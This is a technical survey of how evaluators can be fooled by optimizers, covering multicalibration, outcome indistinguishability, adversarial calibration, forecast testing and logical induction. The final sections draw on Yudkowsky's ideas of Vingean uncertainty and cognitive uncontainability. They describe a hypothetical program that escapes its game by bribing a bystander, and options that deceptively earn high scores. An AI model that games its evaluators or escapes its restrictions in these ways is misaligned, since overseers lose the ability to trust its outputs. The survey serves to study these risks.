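- *Multicalibration* requires this at every score level. Among the members of a group that the evaluator scores at v, the average true probability must be within α of v. The definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because some score levels contain too few members to check.

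Multiaccuracy is a weaker guarantee because it only requires an evaluator's scores to be right on average within each group. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of success, an evaluator can meet this requirement for that group by scoring half of the members at 0 and half at 1.

A group here is any set of options that a chosen kind of computation can recognise, such as all molecules with a certain combination of four features. The list could include every sufficiently large group that a polynomial-size circuit can recognise.

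### Correcting one error at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration with a simple loop:

1. Start with a score of 1/2 for every option, or with the scores of an existing program.
2. Look for a listed group and a score level at which the average score differs from the average outcome by more than α.
3. Shift the scores of those members by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such error remains.

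Suppose a laboratory has 100 molecules and lists two groups, those with a ring of atoms and those with fluorine. Of the 40 molecules with only a ring, 20% are active, compared with 80% of the 20 with both features and 50% of the 40 with only fluorine. With α = 5%, the loop makes three corrections. The last column adds up, over all the molecules, the squared difference between each molecule's score and the active share among molecules with the same features.

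| Step | Ring only | Both | Fluorine only | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.4 |
| Correct the ring group at 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 4.8 |
| Correct the fluorine group at 40% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Correct the ring group at 40% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 |

The first correction moves the scores of the 20 overlapping molecules from 50% to 40%, further from the correct figure of 80%. But it still lowers the total squared error, which is why the loop always stops.

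Suppose the scores of some members are too low by δ on average. If member i's score is too low by eᵢ, adding δ to it changes its squared error from eᵢ² to (eᵢ − δ)², a reduction of 2δeᵢ − δ². The eᵢ average δ, so the reduction averages 2δ² − δ² = δ² per member. In the table's first correction, δ is 0.1 and there are 60 members, so the total squared error falls by 0.6.

The loop sorts scores into levels of width α and skips any level that contains less than α² of its group. If every listed group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, each correction affects at least a fraction α²γ of the population and lowers the average squared error by at least α⁴γ. That error starts at no more than 1/4, so the loop makes at most 1/(4α⁴γ) corrections, which is 25,000 when α and γ are both 0.1. Estimating the averages from a sample changes only the constant in this bound.

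The limit doesn't depend on how many groups are on the list or how complicated the true probabilities are. If circuits of size s can recognise the groups, a circuit of size about s/(α⁴γ) can compute the final scores. Multicalibration also reduces accuracy very little, if at all, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities on average.

### What the list costs

The loop has to find each error before correcting it. Checking groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which may be enormous if the list contains every group that a circuit of a certain size can recognise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding the errors is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does noticeably better. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are lists for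 which every method needs time that grows as a fixed power of the number of groups. A small multicalibrated evaluator may therefore exist even if no one can find it quickly.

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) determined how much is necessary if the same option must always get the same score. It measures error by adding up the gaps at all score levels, weighted by how often each level occurs. To get this error below ε, an evaluator needs about 1/ε³ labelled examples, while earlier fixed-score methods needed about 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 examples instead of 64 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

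Earlier methods that matched the 1/ε³ rate produced evaluators that choose scores partly at random, which an optimizer can exploit. One of Noarov and Roth's examples has two equally common options, one always bad and one always good. The evaluator scores the bad option at 1/3 two times out of three and at 2/3 otherwise, and swaps those two scores for the good option. This evaluator is perfectly calibrated, but an optimizer that can resubmit the bad option needs only three tries on average to get a score of 2/3. To avoid random scores, Noarov and Roth's algorithm first estimates a range for each option's success rate, which is narrow for common options and wide for rare ones. It then trains an evaluator that may choose at random only among scores near that range, and fixes the random choices in advance.

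A well-chosen list of tests can also make better use of limited data. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must detect obstructions. With a 1% error rate, the car could still miss every parked vehicle and pedestrian if these appear in less than 1% of images. If the designers have too little data to reduce all errors, they can choose tests for large obstructions and accept more mistakes about leaves and plastic bags. This works only if they know which errors matter.

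### Four levels of outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, reformulate the guarantee in the language of cryptography. Nature draws an individual i and an outcome o*, which is 0 or 1. The evaluator's score p(i) defines an alternative outcome o, drawn from a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(i). The evaluator is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

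|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The illustration is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which they are. The guarantee becomes stronger as the board gets more access to the program:

1. With *no access*, the board sees only the files and outcomes.
2. With *sample access*, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
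3. With *oracle access*, it can ask for predictions about any other patients, including invented ones.
4. With *code access*, it can read the whole program.

No access corresponds to multiaccuracy. To check a group S, the board can use a test that outputs 1 when the patient belongs to S and survived. The test's probabilities of outputting 1 on real and simulated outcomes differ by the fraction of patients in S times the error in the average score for S. Conversely, any test A defines two groups, the patients for whom it outputs 1 when told they survived and those for whom it outputs 1 when told they died. If the scores are accurate on average in both groups, A can't distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

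Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way, because a test that is given the prediction can examine each score level separately. With either type of access, an evaluator of size about s/ε² can pass every test of size s, no matter how complicated nature is.

### Tests that query the evaluator

The correction loop also works for oracle access and code access, but the evaluator grows much faster. To correct an error exposed by a test, the new evaluator must include the test. If the test queries the evaluator q times, the new evaluator must also include up to q copies of the old one, so its size can multiply by about q at every step. Dwork and colleagues get an upper limit of s × q^(O(1/ε²)) on the evaluator's size for oracle access. For code access, the exponent grows exponentially in 1/ε².

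They also prove that some of this growth is unavoidable, assuming that counting cliques is hard. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network, all connected to one another. We can count 4-cliques by taking each point in turn, counting the triangles among its neighbours, adding up the results and dividing by 4. Counting 5-cliques reduces to counting 4-cliques in the same way, and so on.

Suppose an evaluator must answer questions about cliques of every size up to k. One test checks its answers about triangles. The next uses its answers about triangles to check its answers about 4-cliques, another uses those to check its answers about 5-cliques, and so on up to k. Each test takes only about d³ steps for a network of d points, because the tests for larger cliques get the answers about smaller ones from the evaluator instead of computing them. But an evaluator that passes every test must be able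 to count k-cliques.

The evaluator can pass despite some wrong answers, so the full proof recovers correct counts from an evaluator that is right on most inputs. If counting k-cliques takes time d^(ck) for some constant c, no substantially faster evaluator can pass the tests with ε = 1/(100k). A second lower bound uses the weaker assumption that some problem solvable with polynomial memory has no efficient randomised algorithm. This bound applies to much smaller values of ε and to a distribution that may take exponential time to sample.

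Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query the programs they inspect, since this lets them run much stronger tests with the same computing power. This means that passing every test from a weak auditor that can query the program may take far more computing power than the auditor has.

### What a multicalibrated score leaves open

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) points out that multiaccuracy is the same as a notion of indistinguishability that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan studied in complexity theory in 2009. The paper then uses multicalibration, a stronger notion, to describe what remains hidden from the tests.

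A multicalibrated evaluator sorts the options into about 1/ε pieces, one for each score. Within any piece that isn't too small, no listed test can distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of a single biased coin. If the average in a piece is 30%, no listed test can pick out a part of it where the average is noticeably higher or lower, except for parts so small that they barely affect the piece's average.

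When each option is definitely good or bad, the piece must also contain a *hardcore set*, on which no listed test can predict outcomes much better than a fair coin. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this set's share of the piece is at least twice that of the rarer outcome. In the 30% piece, the hardcore set makes up about 60% of the options, with essentially all the good ones and an equal number of bad ones. Earlier versions of this result assumed that the outcomes were hard to predict, but this one applies to any function. If the outcomes are easy to predict, nearly every piece is almost entirely good or almost entirely bad, and the hardcore sets are tiny.

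*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) measures the same hidden part by how much noise is needed to conceal everything the tests can detect. In the 30% piece, changing two-sevenths of the bad outcomes to good, only 20% of the labels, makes the outcomes look like fair coin tosses. An easily predictable function would need changes to half its labels. The paper proves that multicalibration yields one way of adding noise that is nearly optimal for many measures of prediction error at once.

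An optimizer that can identify the bad options in a hardcore set can exploit the set by offering only those options. Each has a score of 30% but a value of zero, and the evaluator could not have detected this with any of the listed tests.

### Passing tests larger than the evaluator

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that an evaluator can pass tests much larger than itself. For any function of n bits, some evaluator of size s, where s is polynomial in n, passes every no-access test of size up to s^100 with ε = 1/10. The usual construction produces an evaluator somewhat larger than the tests it passes, which seems useless against a stronger opponent.

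The proof again depends on squared error. If an evaluator of size s fails a test of size s^100, we build the test into the evaluator. The new evaluator is much larger, so it must pass much larger tests. But each such change lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Eventually the evaluator passes every test of size up to the hundredth power of its own.

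Earlier work appeared to rule this out. For any given evaluator size, some functions are slightly too complex for the evaluator to approximate, and a slightly larger test can compute such a function and compare. Dwork and Tankala avoid the problem by letting s depend on the function. If an evaluator of one size fails because the function is slightly too complex for it, a larger evaluator can compute the function.

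The required size has a fixed upper limit, but their bound for this example is n raised to the power 10^300. The theorem also proves only that the evaluator exists and gives no fast way to find it. It still has theoretical uses. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, use it to study which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can test from a fixed number of labelled examples. Up to a small error, these are the properties that depend only on the function's averages over a fixed number of groups of inputs, where another small circuit can sort inputs into the groups.

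### Good decisions without accurate scores

People who use the same scores may weigh mistakes differently, as in the umbrella example. An evaluator is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss function in a chosen family, someone who acts on its scores does about as well as someone who follows the best rule in a benchmark class. Multicalibration guarantees this.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reverse is false. Suppose half of all options are good, but no rule in the benchmark class can predict which. An evaluator that scores every option at 50% then does as well as any of these rules. Raising the good options to 100% and leaving the rest at 50% can only improve decisions, so the new evaluator is also an omnipredictor. But its average score is 75%, while only 50% of the options are good. If someone bought a ticket for each option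 that pays a dollar if the option is good, using the score as the price, they would lose an average of 25 cents per ticket. They would break even with the original scores.

The same paper considers a stronger condition, *loss outcome indistinguishability*. For every benchmark rule, the advantage of acting on the scores instead must be about the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the scores. Under mild conditions on the loss functions, this does require forms of both calibration and multiaccuracy. A buyer who needs trustworthy prices should therefore ask for a stronger guarantee than omniprediction.

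### When the optimizer chooses the cases

All these guarantees concern options drawn from a fixed distribution. A test with access to the evaluator's code may use it only to judge cases drawn from that distribution, whereas an optimizer can use the code to choose which case the evaluator sees.

Suppose an optimizer draws a thousand random molecules and submits the one with the highest score. If the evaluator is perfectly calibrated, the winner's expected value equals its score, because the choice depends only on the scores and each score is right on average. So under this mild form of selection, the evaluator doesn't need to be an exact Bayesian to avoid the optimizer's curse.

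Approximate calibration can remove much of this protection. With α = 0.1, the definition exempts score levels that contain less than 1% of a group. If the top level contains 0.9% of all molecules, its scores may be wrong by any amount, and the highest-scoring of a thousand random molecules will come from that level more than 99.9% of the time.

Noarov and Roth's measure has no exempt levels, but selection can multiply the error. Choosing the best of N makes any set of molecules at most N times as common among the winners as in the original distribution, so the average gap between the winners' scores and values can be up to N times the original calibration error. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points for the best of a thousand, the error must be at most 0.0001. At the optimal rate for multicalibration, that takes on the order of a trillion examples.

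A directed search is worse because it can find errors too rare to noticeably affect an average. The quirk in the earlier drug example affected one molecule in a billion, so even an error of 100 percentage points on all the flawed molecules would change the overall average by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The laboratory could put the flawed molecules on its list as a group if it knew how to recognise them, but otherwise it would need to sample about a billion molecules at random to include even one. An optimizer that writes its own inputs, like the company that puts a signature into a loan application, can choose an input that the original distribution would almost never produce.

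A buyer can also lose money on common inputs. If half of the factoring tickets pay and no efficient test can identify which ones, a price of 50 cents for every ticket passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues describe such a price as the best understanding of nature that is computationally feasible. But a buyer who pays it loses money to a seller who knows the factors and sells only the worthless tickets, which make up half the distribution. The tests don't prevent this loss because a list of efficient tests can't include the seller's rule for choosing tickets.

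Supersimulators extend the list to rules more powerful than the evaluator, but with a large margin of error. If the optimizer's rule keeps half of the options, an ε of 1/10 allows the average score of those options to be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. If the rule keeps less than 10% of the options, the same ε allows an error of any size.

### Preparing for a change in distribution

A partial solution is to list the selections an optimizer might make. Noarov and Roth define multicalibration using weights instead of groups, so the scores must remain calibrated after we reweight the options by any function on the list. Each reweighting gives a different distribution, so a single evaluator can be calibrated for many distributions at once. Gopalan and Hu include domain adaptation, which means using a predictor on a population other than the one it was trained on, among the applications of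 multicalibration.

The guarantee follows from the definition. Suppose the optimizer makes some options more common, but none more than B times as common as before, and each option's probability of success stays the same. If the corresponding weights, divided by B, are on the list, the calibration error after the shift is at most B times ε. A laboratory might know that molecule-generating programs favour large molecules. If it lists weights that make large molecules up to five times as common, an error of 1% becomes at most 5%, whichever program supplies the molecules.

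This protects the laboratory from shifts that it can describe and that aren't too extreme. If an optimizer always submits the same molecule out of 10³⁰ equally likely ones, its B is 10³⁰.

The laboratory can also extend its list after being fooled. Dwork and colleagues show that when new measurements or tests expose an error, the evaluator can continue the correction loop from its current scores. The number of corrections stays limited because each one uses up some of the squared error. This limit is useful for common errors, but correcting an error of 50 percentage points on one molecule in a billion reduces the average squared error by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An optimizer could therefore exploit up to a billion such flaws before the evaluator could be sure that none were left. If the opponent adapts after every round, a guarantee has to cover the sequence of forecasts itself, without assuming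 a fixed distribution.

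## Forecasters tested by an adversary over time

Suppose an evaluator announces a probability of rain every evening, and an opponent who has heard the forecast decides whether it rains the next day. There is no fixed distribution to learn, so we can judge the evaluator only by its record. The usual standard is calibration over time, which means it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. An optimizer that sees an evaluator's scores is like this opponent, because it can choose its next submission in response to them.

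### Why a fixed method fails

Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster's own prior assigns probability 1 to the forecaster being calibrated in the long run, but he doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can, by making the chance of rain depend on the forecast and never equal it. For example, the chance of rain is 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%.

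Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an even simpler rule for the opponent:

- If the forecast is below 50%, it rains.
- If the forecast is 50% or more, it stays dry.

Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent needs hardly any computing power, because it only has to hear the forecast.

This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, which allows a Bayesian forecaster to fail on a set of sequences with a total prior probability of zero. Against this opponent, the forecaster gives each day's actual weather a probability of at most 1/2. Its prior therefore gives the first n days a probability of at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the opponent's rule always produces a sequence with a prior probability of zero.

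### Hedging between two forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run against the opponent by randomizing. Each day it draws its forecast from a distribution. The opponent may know the distribution but must choose the weather before learning which forecast was drawn.

A proof in Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) treats this as a game. If the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 1/k and be nearly calibrated. It makes no difference who commits first when both sides may randomize (the minimax theorem of game theory), so some randomized strategy is nearly calibrated whatever the opponent does. The proof doesn't produce that strategy, and searching for it directly would be hopeless because even ten days of forecasts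 in steps of 10% give 11^1,023 fixed strategies to mix.

A much simpler method is what Foster and Hart call forecast hedging. Suppose that after forecasts of 40% it has rained on 3 more days than expected, and after forecasts of 50% on 1 day fewer than expected. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the 40% record and improve the 50% record, while a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squares of the two running errors rises on average by 0.15 plus the square of that day's error. The 0.15 shrinks if the possible forecasts are closer together.

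The forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors, or one with no error, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do this. Foster and Hart suggest the name "backcasting", since the method only corrects past errors.

Randomizing works only if the forecaster keeps its draw secret until the opponent has acted. Otherwise, the calibration error may never shrink, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. They show that the forecaster doesn't need to randomize if it can announce two nearby probabilities and have its calibration judged using whichever is closer to the outcome.

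Foster and Hart relax the standard differently, by grouping nearby forecasts together. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50% against the opponent's two-line rule. It rains after every forecast of 49.9% and never after a forecast of 50%, so neither forecast is calibrated on its own. But it rains on half the days overall, which is close to the forecasts when they are grouped. A deterministic method can always achieve this smoothed calibration, even when the opponent hears each forecast first. Foster and Hart argue that decision-makers lose little under the weaker standard, since someone who reacts gradually to forecasts treats 49.9% and 50% almost alike. However, a bettor who reacts sharply, buying rain tickets at 49.9 cents and selling them at 50, would still win about 50 cents a day.

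### Correcting past errors on a list of tests

In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer turned the correction of past errors into a general method, which they called defensive forecasting. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) introduces it with a single test of whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The forecaster announces 0% on the first day. On each later day, it announces 100% if the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of its forecasts, and 0% otherwise, which amounts to repeating yesterday's weather. After T days, its average forecast is within 1/T of the share of rainy days, whatever the opponent does.

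If rainy and dry days alternate, however, every forecast after the first day can be wrong while the average is nearly perfect. The guarantee covers only the tests on the list, so a forecaster that wants more protection needs a longer list. Each test gives every day a weight, which may depend on the day's circumstances x and on the forecast p, and checks whether the weighted errors average out to zero. The weights must change continuously with p. If Φ(x, p) is the list of all the weights and y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the forecaster computes

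S(p) = Σ Φ(x, p)·Φ(xₛ, pₛ) (yₛ − pₛ),

where the sum runs over all past days s. S(p) is positive if there was too much rain, compared with the forecasts, on past days that the tests treat like a day with forecast p. The forecaster then follows three rules:

1. If S(1) is at least 0, announce 100%.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, announce 0%.
3. Otherwise S changes sign somewhere in between, so use binary search to find a p with S(p) = 0.

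In each case (y − p)S(p) is zero or negative for both kinds of weather, so today's error can't add to the accumulated errors. Even if the opponent hears every forecast before choosing the weather, the average error on the tests is at most M/√T, where M is the largest possible length of Φ. The daily work grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests, d. Perdomo and Recht connect this result with outcome indistinguishability, because on the listed tests the weather looks like tosses of coins with the announced probabilities.

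The bound on the average error still allows a large total error. With M = 1, the average error after a million rounds is at most 0.001, but the total can be as large as 1,000. An optimizer could therefore have gotten the evaluator to accept a thousand worthless options as if each had full value.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the method beyond yes-or-no outcomes. One example is a joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states, with tests that also check the correlations between states. The paper's algorithm efficiently handles certain infinite collections of tests and keeps the optimal 1/√T rate.

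It succeeds because it bounds the error on each test separately. Ordinary calibration adds up the errors over a grid of possible forecasts, and this grid becomes enormous when there are many possible outcomes. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) shows that even the smoothed version is probably infeasible in that case. If a forecaster could achieve it in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the required precision, we could use that forecaster to find approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games. It would predict both players' moves, and each player would choose a nearly best reply to the prediction for the other. Once the predictions matched the play, the players would be replying almost optimally to each other. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm finds such equilibria in every two-player game.

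### When the forecaster is the one searching for a good score

When someone tests a forecaster, the tester is the evaluator, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can act as an optimizer by searching for forecasts that pass the test. Checking calibration can't expose such a forecaster, because hedging is enough to make forecasts calibrated without any knowledge of the weather.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test that meets two conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of days, and it must pass anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, with probability at least 1 − ε. For every such test, some randomized forecasting method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of weather.

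As Foster and Vohra explain, the proof again uses the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew how the weather was produced, it could pass by announcing the true probabilities. Since it could do this for each way the weather might be produced, the theorem implies that a single randomized method works for all of them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester, because a random choice among tests that meet the two conditions also meets them.

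Comparing forecasters is easier than judging one alone. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who knows the pattern scores 0. A score of 0.25 isn't enough to show that a forecaster is ignorant, since it would be the best possible score if the weather were a fair coin toss. Foster and Vohra make the same point about a related score based on logarithms.

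### Tests that are easier to run than to fool

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on the absence of such a limit.

A tester with somewhat more computing time than a forecaster can always reject that forecaster on some sequence of weather. Applying the two-line rule to a forecasting method produces a sequence to which the method gives a tiny probability. The test recomputes this sequence and, if it occurs, rejects any forecaster who gave it a tiny probability. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities rarely fails, because failing requires a very improbable sequence to occur.

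Other tests need far less computing power than an ignorant forecaster would need to pass them. In one, the weather encodes a number in binary, followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. The test rejects a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster gave them a probability below ε once the number was known. Checking the factors is quick. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least ε. We could then factor the number in about 1/ε attempts by drawing bits at random according to the forecasts.

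The strongest test in the paper does the same for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This class contains all NP problems and probably many harder ones. The test relies on an *interactive proof*, in which an efficient verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power:

1. The prover claims that some statement is true. In each round it sends a polynomial of degree at most m, and the verifier replies with a random number from a set of q numbers, where q is exponentially large.
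2. If the statement is false, the prover can get away with it only if one of the verifier's random numbers happens to be bad. At most m of the q numbers are bad in each round, so this almost never happens.
3. If the statement is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier. Unless a bad number comes up, only one series of messages from the prover can do so.

Here the weather encodes the whole conversation. The test rejects a forecaster if the verifier would have accepted the conversation, the forecaster treated the verifier's numbers as unpredictable, and the forecaster gave the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because only one series of messages could make it fail, and that series had a probability of at most 1/n. An ignorant forecaster who passes must usually give the right messages a probability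 above 1/n, so it could replace the prover and convince the verifier within roughly n attempts. The test runs in linear time, but fooling it on every sequence requires solving PSPACE-hard problems.

A weak evaluator can sometimes expose a much stronger optimizer, because some answers are easier to check than to find. However, the outcomes being forecast must include those answers. Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs need a complicated source of outcomes, though the factoring test needs only a source that picks two large primes, publishes their product, and then publishes the primes.

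Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, reach the opposite conclusion for simpler sources. If a polynomial-time algorithm produces the weather, a polynomial-time forecaster who doesn't know the algorithm can pass every polynomial-time test that reliably passes informed forecasters. If factoring is hard, this result can't apply to a source that picks primes in secret, because a forecaster who passed the factoring test could factor their product. The result presumably concerns sources that compute each day's probability from the public record. A polynomial-time test would then be useful only against forecasters who don't know the source's secret or have less computing power than the source.

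### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In the factoring and one-way-function bets, an evaluator lost money because it set prices on mathematical questions that it couldn't answer in time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what sensible prices would look like. On each day n, their evaluator sets a price for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. A separate process slowly publishes proved theorems.

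A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices. It is efficient if it needs only polynomial time in n to work out its strategy for day n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day and eventually gain 50 cents a day without risk. A *logical inductor* is an evaluator that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can achieve this:

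1. List all efficient traders, and on day n consider the first n.
2. Give each trader various budgets, and scale down its orders so that it can never lose more than its budget b.
3. Combine all these versions into one fund, in which trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
4. Set prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing from the day's trades, whichever statements turn out to be true.

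If any trader exploited the market, the value of its fixed share of the fund would grow without limit. The other traders' weighted losses never exceed two dollars, so the whole fund would also grow without limit, which the last step prevents.

That step would fail if traders could react abruptly to prices. A statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" works like the opponent's two-line rule. If traders bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, every price would lead to a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so at some price in between, the traders neither buy nor sell.

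A logical inductor learns many patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the inductor assigns a high probability by day n to the program's nth output being one of these three, long before it could run the program. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor gives each one a probability of about 10% of being a 7.

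The guarantee doesn't cover traders outside the efficient class. For example, if factoring is hard, a trader that can still factor could win on a new factoring ticket every day. The guarantee also doesn't cover the bettor in the one-way-function bet, because no fixed program generates the new secret the bettor draws each day.

The algorithm also needs more computing power than the traders it guards against. It has to run every trader on its list, including some that take n^100 steps a day and others that take n^1,000, so no polynomial limits its running time.

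Losses can be enormous before the prices settle. Even if the fund never gains more than one dollar in total, trader number 100 with a budget of one dollar has a weight of 2^(−101), so it could still win up to 3 × 2^101 dollars, more than 10^30. The criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so an evaluator that has to make one important decision could meet it and still get that decision wrong.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay above 99 cents, or above any other chosen level below a dollar. A program that could do this for every such level could also decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do. Defensive forecasting protects against a much narrower range of opponents, but its users can calculate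 in advance that an error bound of 1/√T falls to 1% after T = 10,000 rounds.

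## Expecting to be fooled without knowing how

An evaluator that uses multicalibration, defensive forecasting or logical induction is still exposed to errors outside the class of tests or traders it prepared for. It can anticipate a specific kind of bad input, as a laboratory does when it adds a known type of flawed molecule to its list. It can also expect a strong enough search to return a bad input without knowing what kind. A laboratory can expect this and act on it even if it has never seen a flawed molecule.

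### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that it can be reasonable to expect an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In one example, Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. An amateur guessing the next move can only pick the best one they can find, whichever player's turn it is, yet they can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will arrive without knowing the route, as long as they know that the friend wants to get there and is able to.

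Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore could not build a player stronger than themselves and still predict its every move, but they knew it would try to win.

The same entry describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably seen something you missed,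 and your chances of winning are probably worse than you thought.

This difference exists only because you can't compute where all the moves lead. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) noted that better predictors produce stronger random players, and that someone who had solved chess would produce a perfect one.

An evaluator that can't compute what its evidence implies can learn about values from the optimizer's choice, though an exact Bayesian would learn nothing about them from it. If a seller who can factor offers a factoring ticket for 50 cents, the evaluator can infer that the ticket is worthless without knowing any factors, as long as it knows the seller's aim and ability. Similarly, if the optimizer aims for a high score, the evaluator can confidently predict a high score, but not a high value.

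### Options that an evaluator would not recognise

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, but the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than us overall, because a program can also surprise us by searching where people rarely look.

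Sometimes we wouldn't recognise a strategy even if we saw it. *Strong Uncontainability*, another Arbital entry, gives the example of someone from the tenth century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. They wouldn't expect it to cool a house, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature. This person lacks information as well as computing power, whereas the chess novice knows all the rules, but in both cases inspecting an option closely may not reveal what it will do.

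How often this happens depends on the domain. *Rich Domain* calls a domain rich, relative to us, if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if the rules we know don't let us easily set firm limits on what is possible. Human psychology is probably rich, since people have discovered many surprising ways to influence one another. We understand chemistry better, and we can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

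An evaluator can therefore reduce the danger by restricting the optimizer to a domain with known limits, but it also has to make sure the restriction holds. Yudkowsky gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that goes outside the game by using its computer's transistors as a radio and bribing a bystander to attack its opponent.

### Putting a price on the danger

Suppose an option is worth 10 if it is sound and −1,000 if it is deceptive, meaning that it gets a high score it doesn't deserve. If the evaluator thinks an option has a probability q of being deceptive, the option's expected value is

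10(1 − q) − 1,000q = 10 − 1,010q.

If one option in a million is deceptive, a random option is worth almost exactly 10 on average. If a strong search returns a deceptive option half the time, its result is worth −495 on average. The search breaks even when q, the probability that it returns a deceptive option, is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. The evaluator can make this calculation even if it can't tell deceptive options from sound ones.

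However, it needs an estimate of q. Yudkowsky's arguments give reason to think that q rises with the strength of the search, but they don't establish how quickly. To be 95% confident that q is below the break-even point, the evaluator would need to check about 300 of the search's results and find them all sound. Each check requires finding out what an option is actually worth, and the bound on q applies only to searches of that strength.

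An evaluator that can't establish this could reject everything a strong search returns, which is safe but useless. In the discussion of *Expected Creative Surprises*, one reader suggested a similar policy for betting against someone better informed, buying only at a low price and selling only at a high one. A reply pointed out that this also means passing up some combinations of bets that are certain to pay. In the earlier bet on a one-way function, the only completely safe policy is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, so nobody would have a reason to trade.

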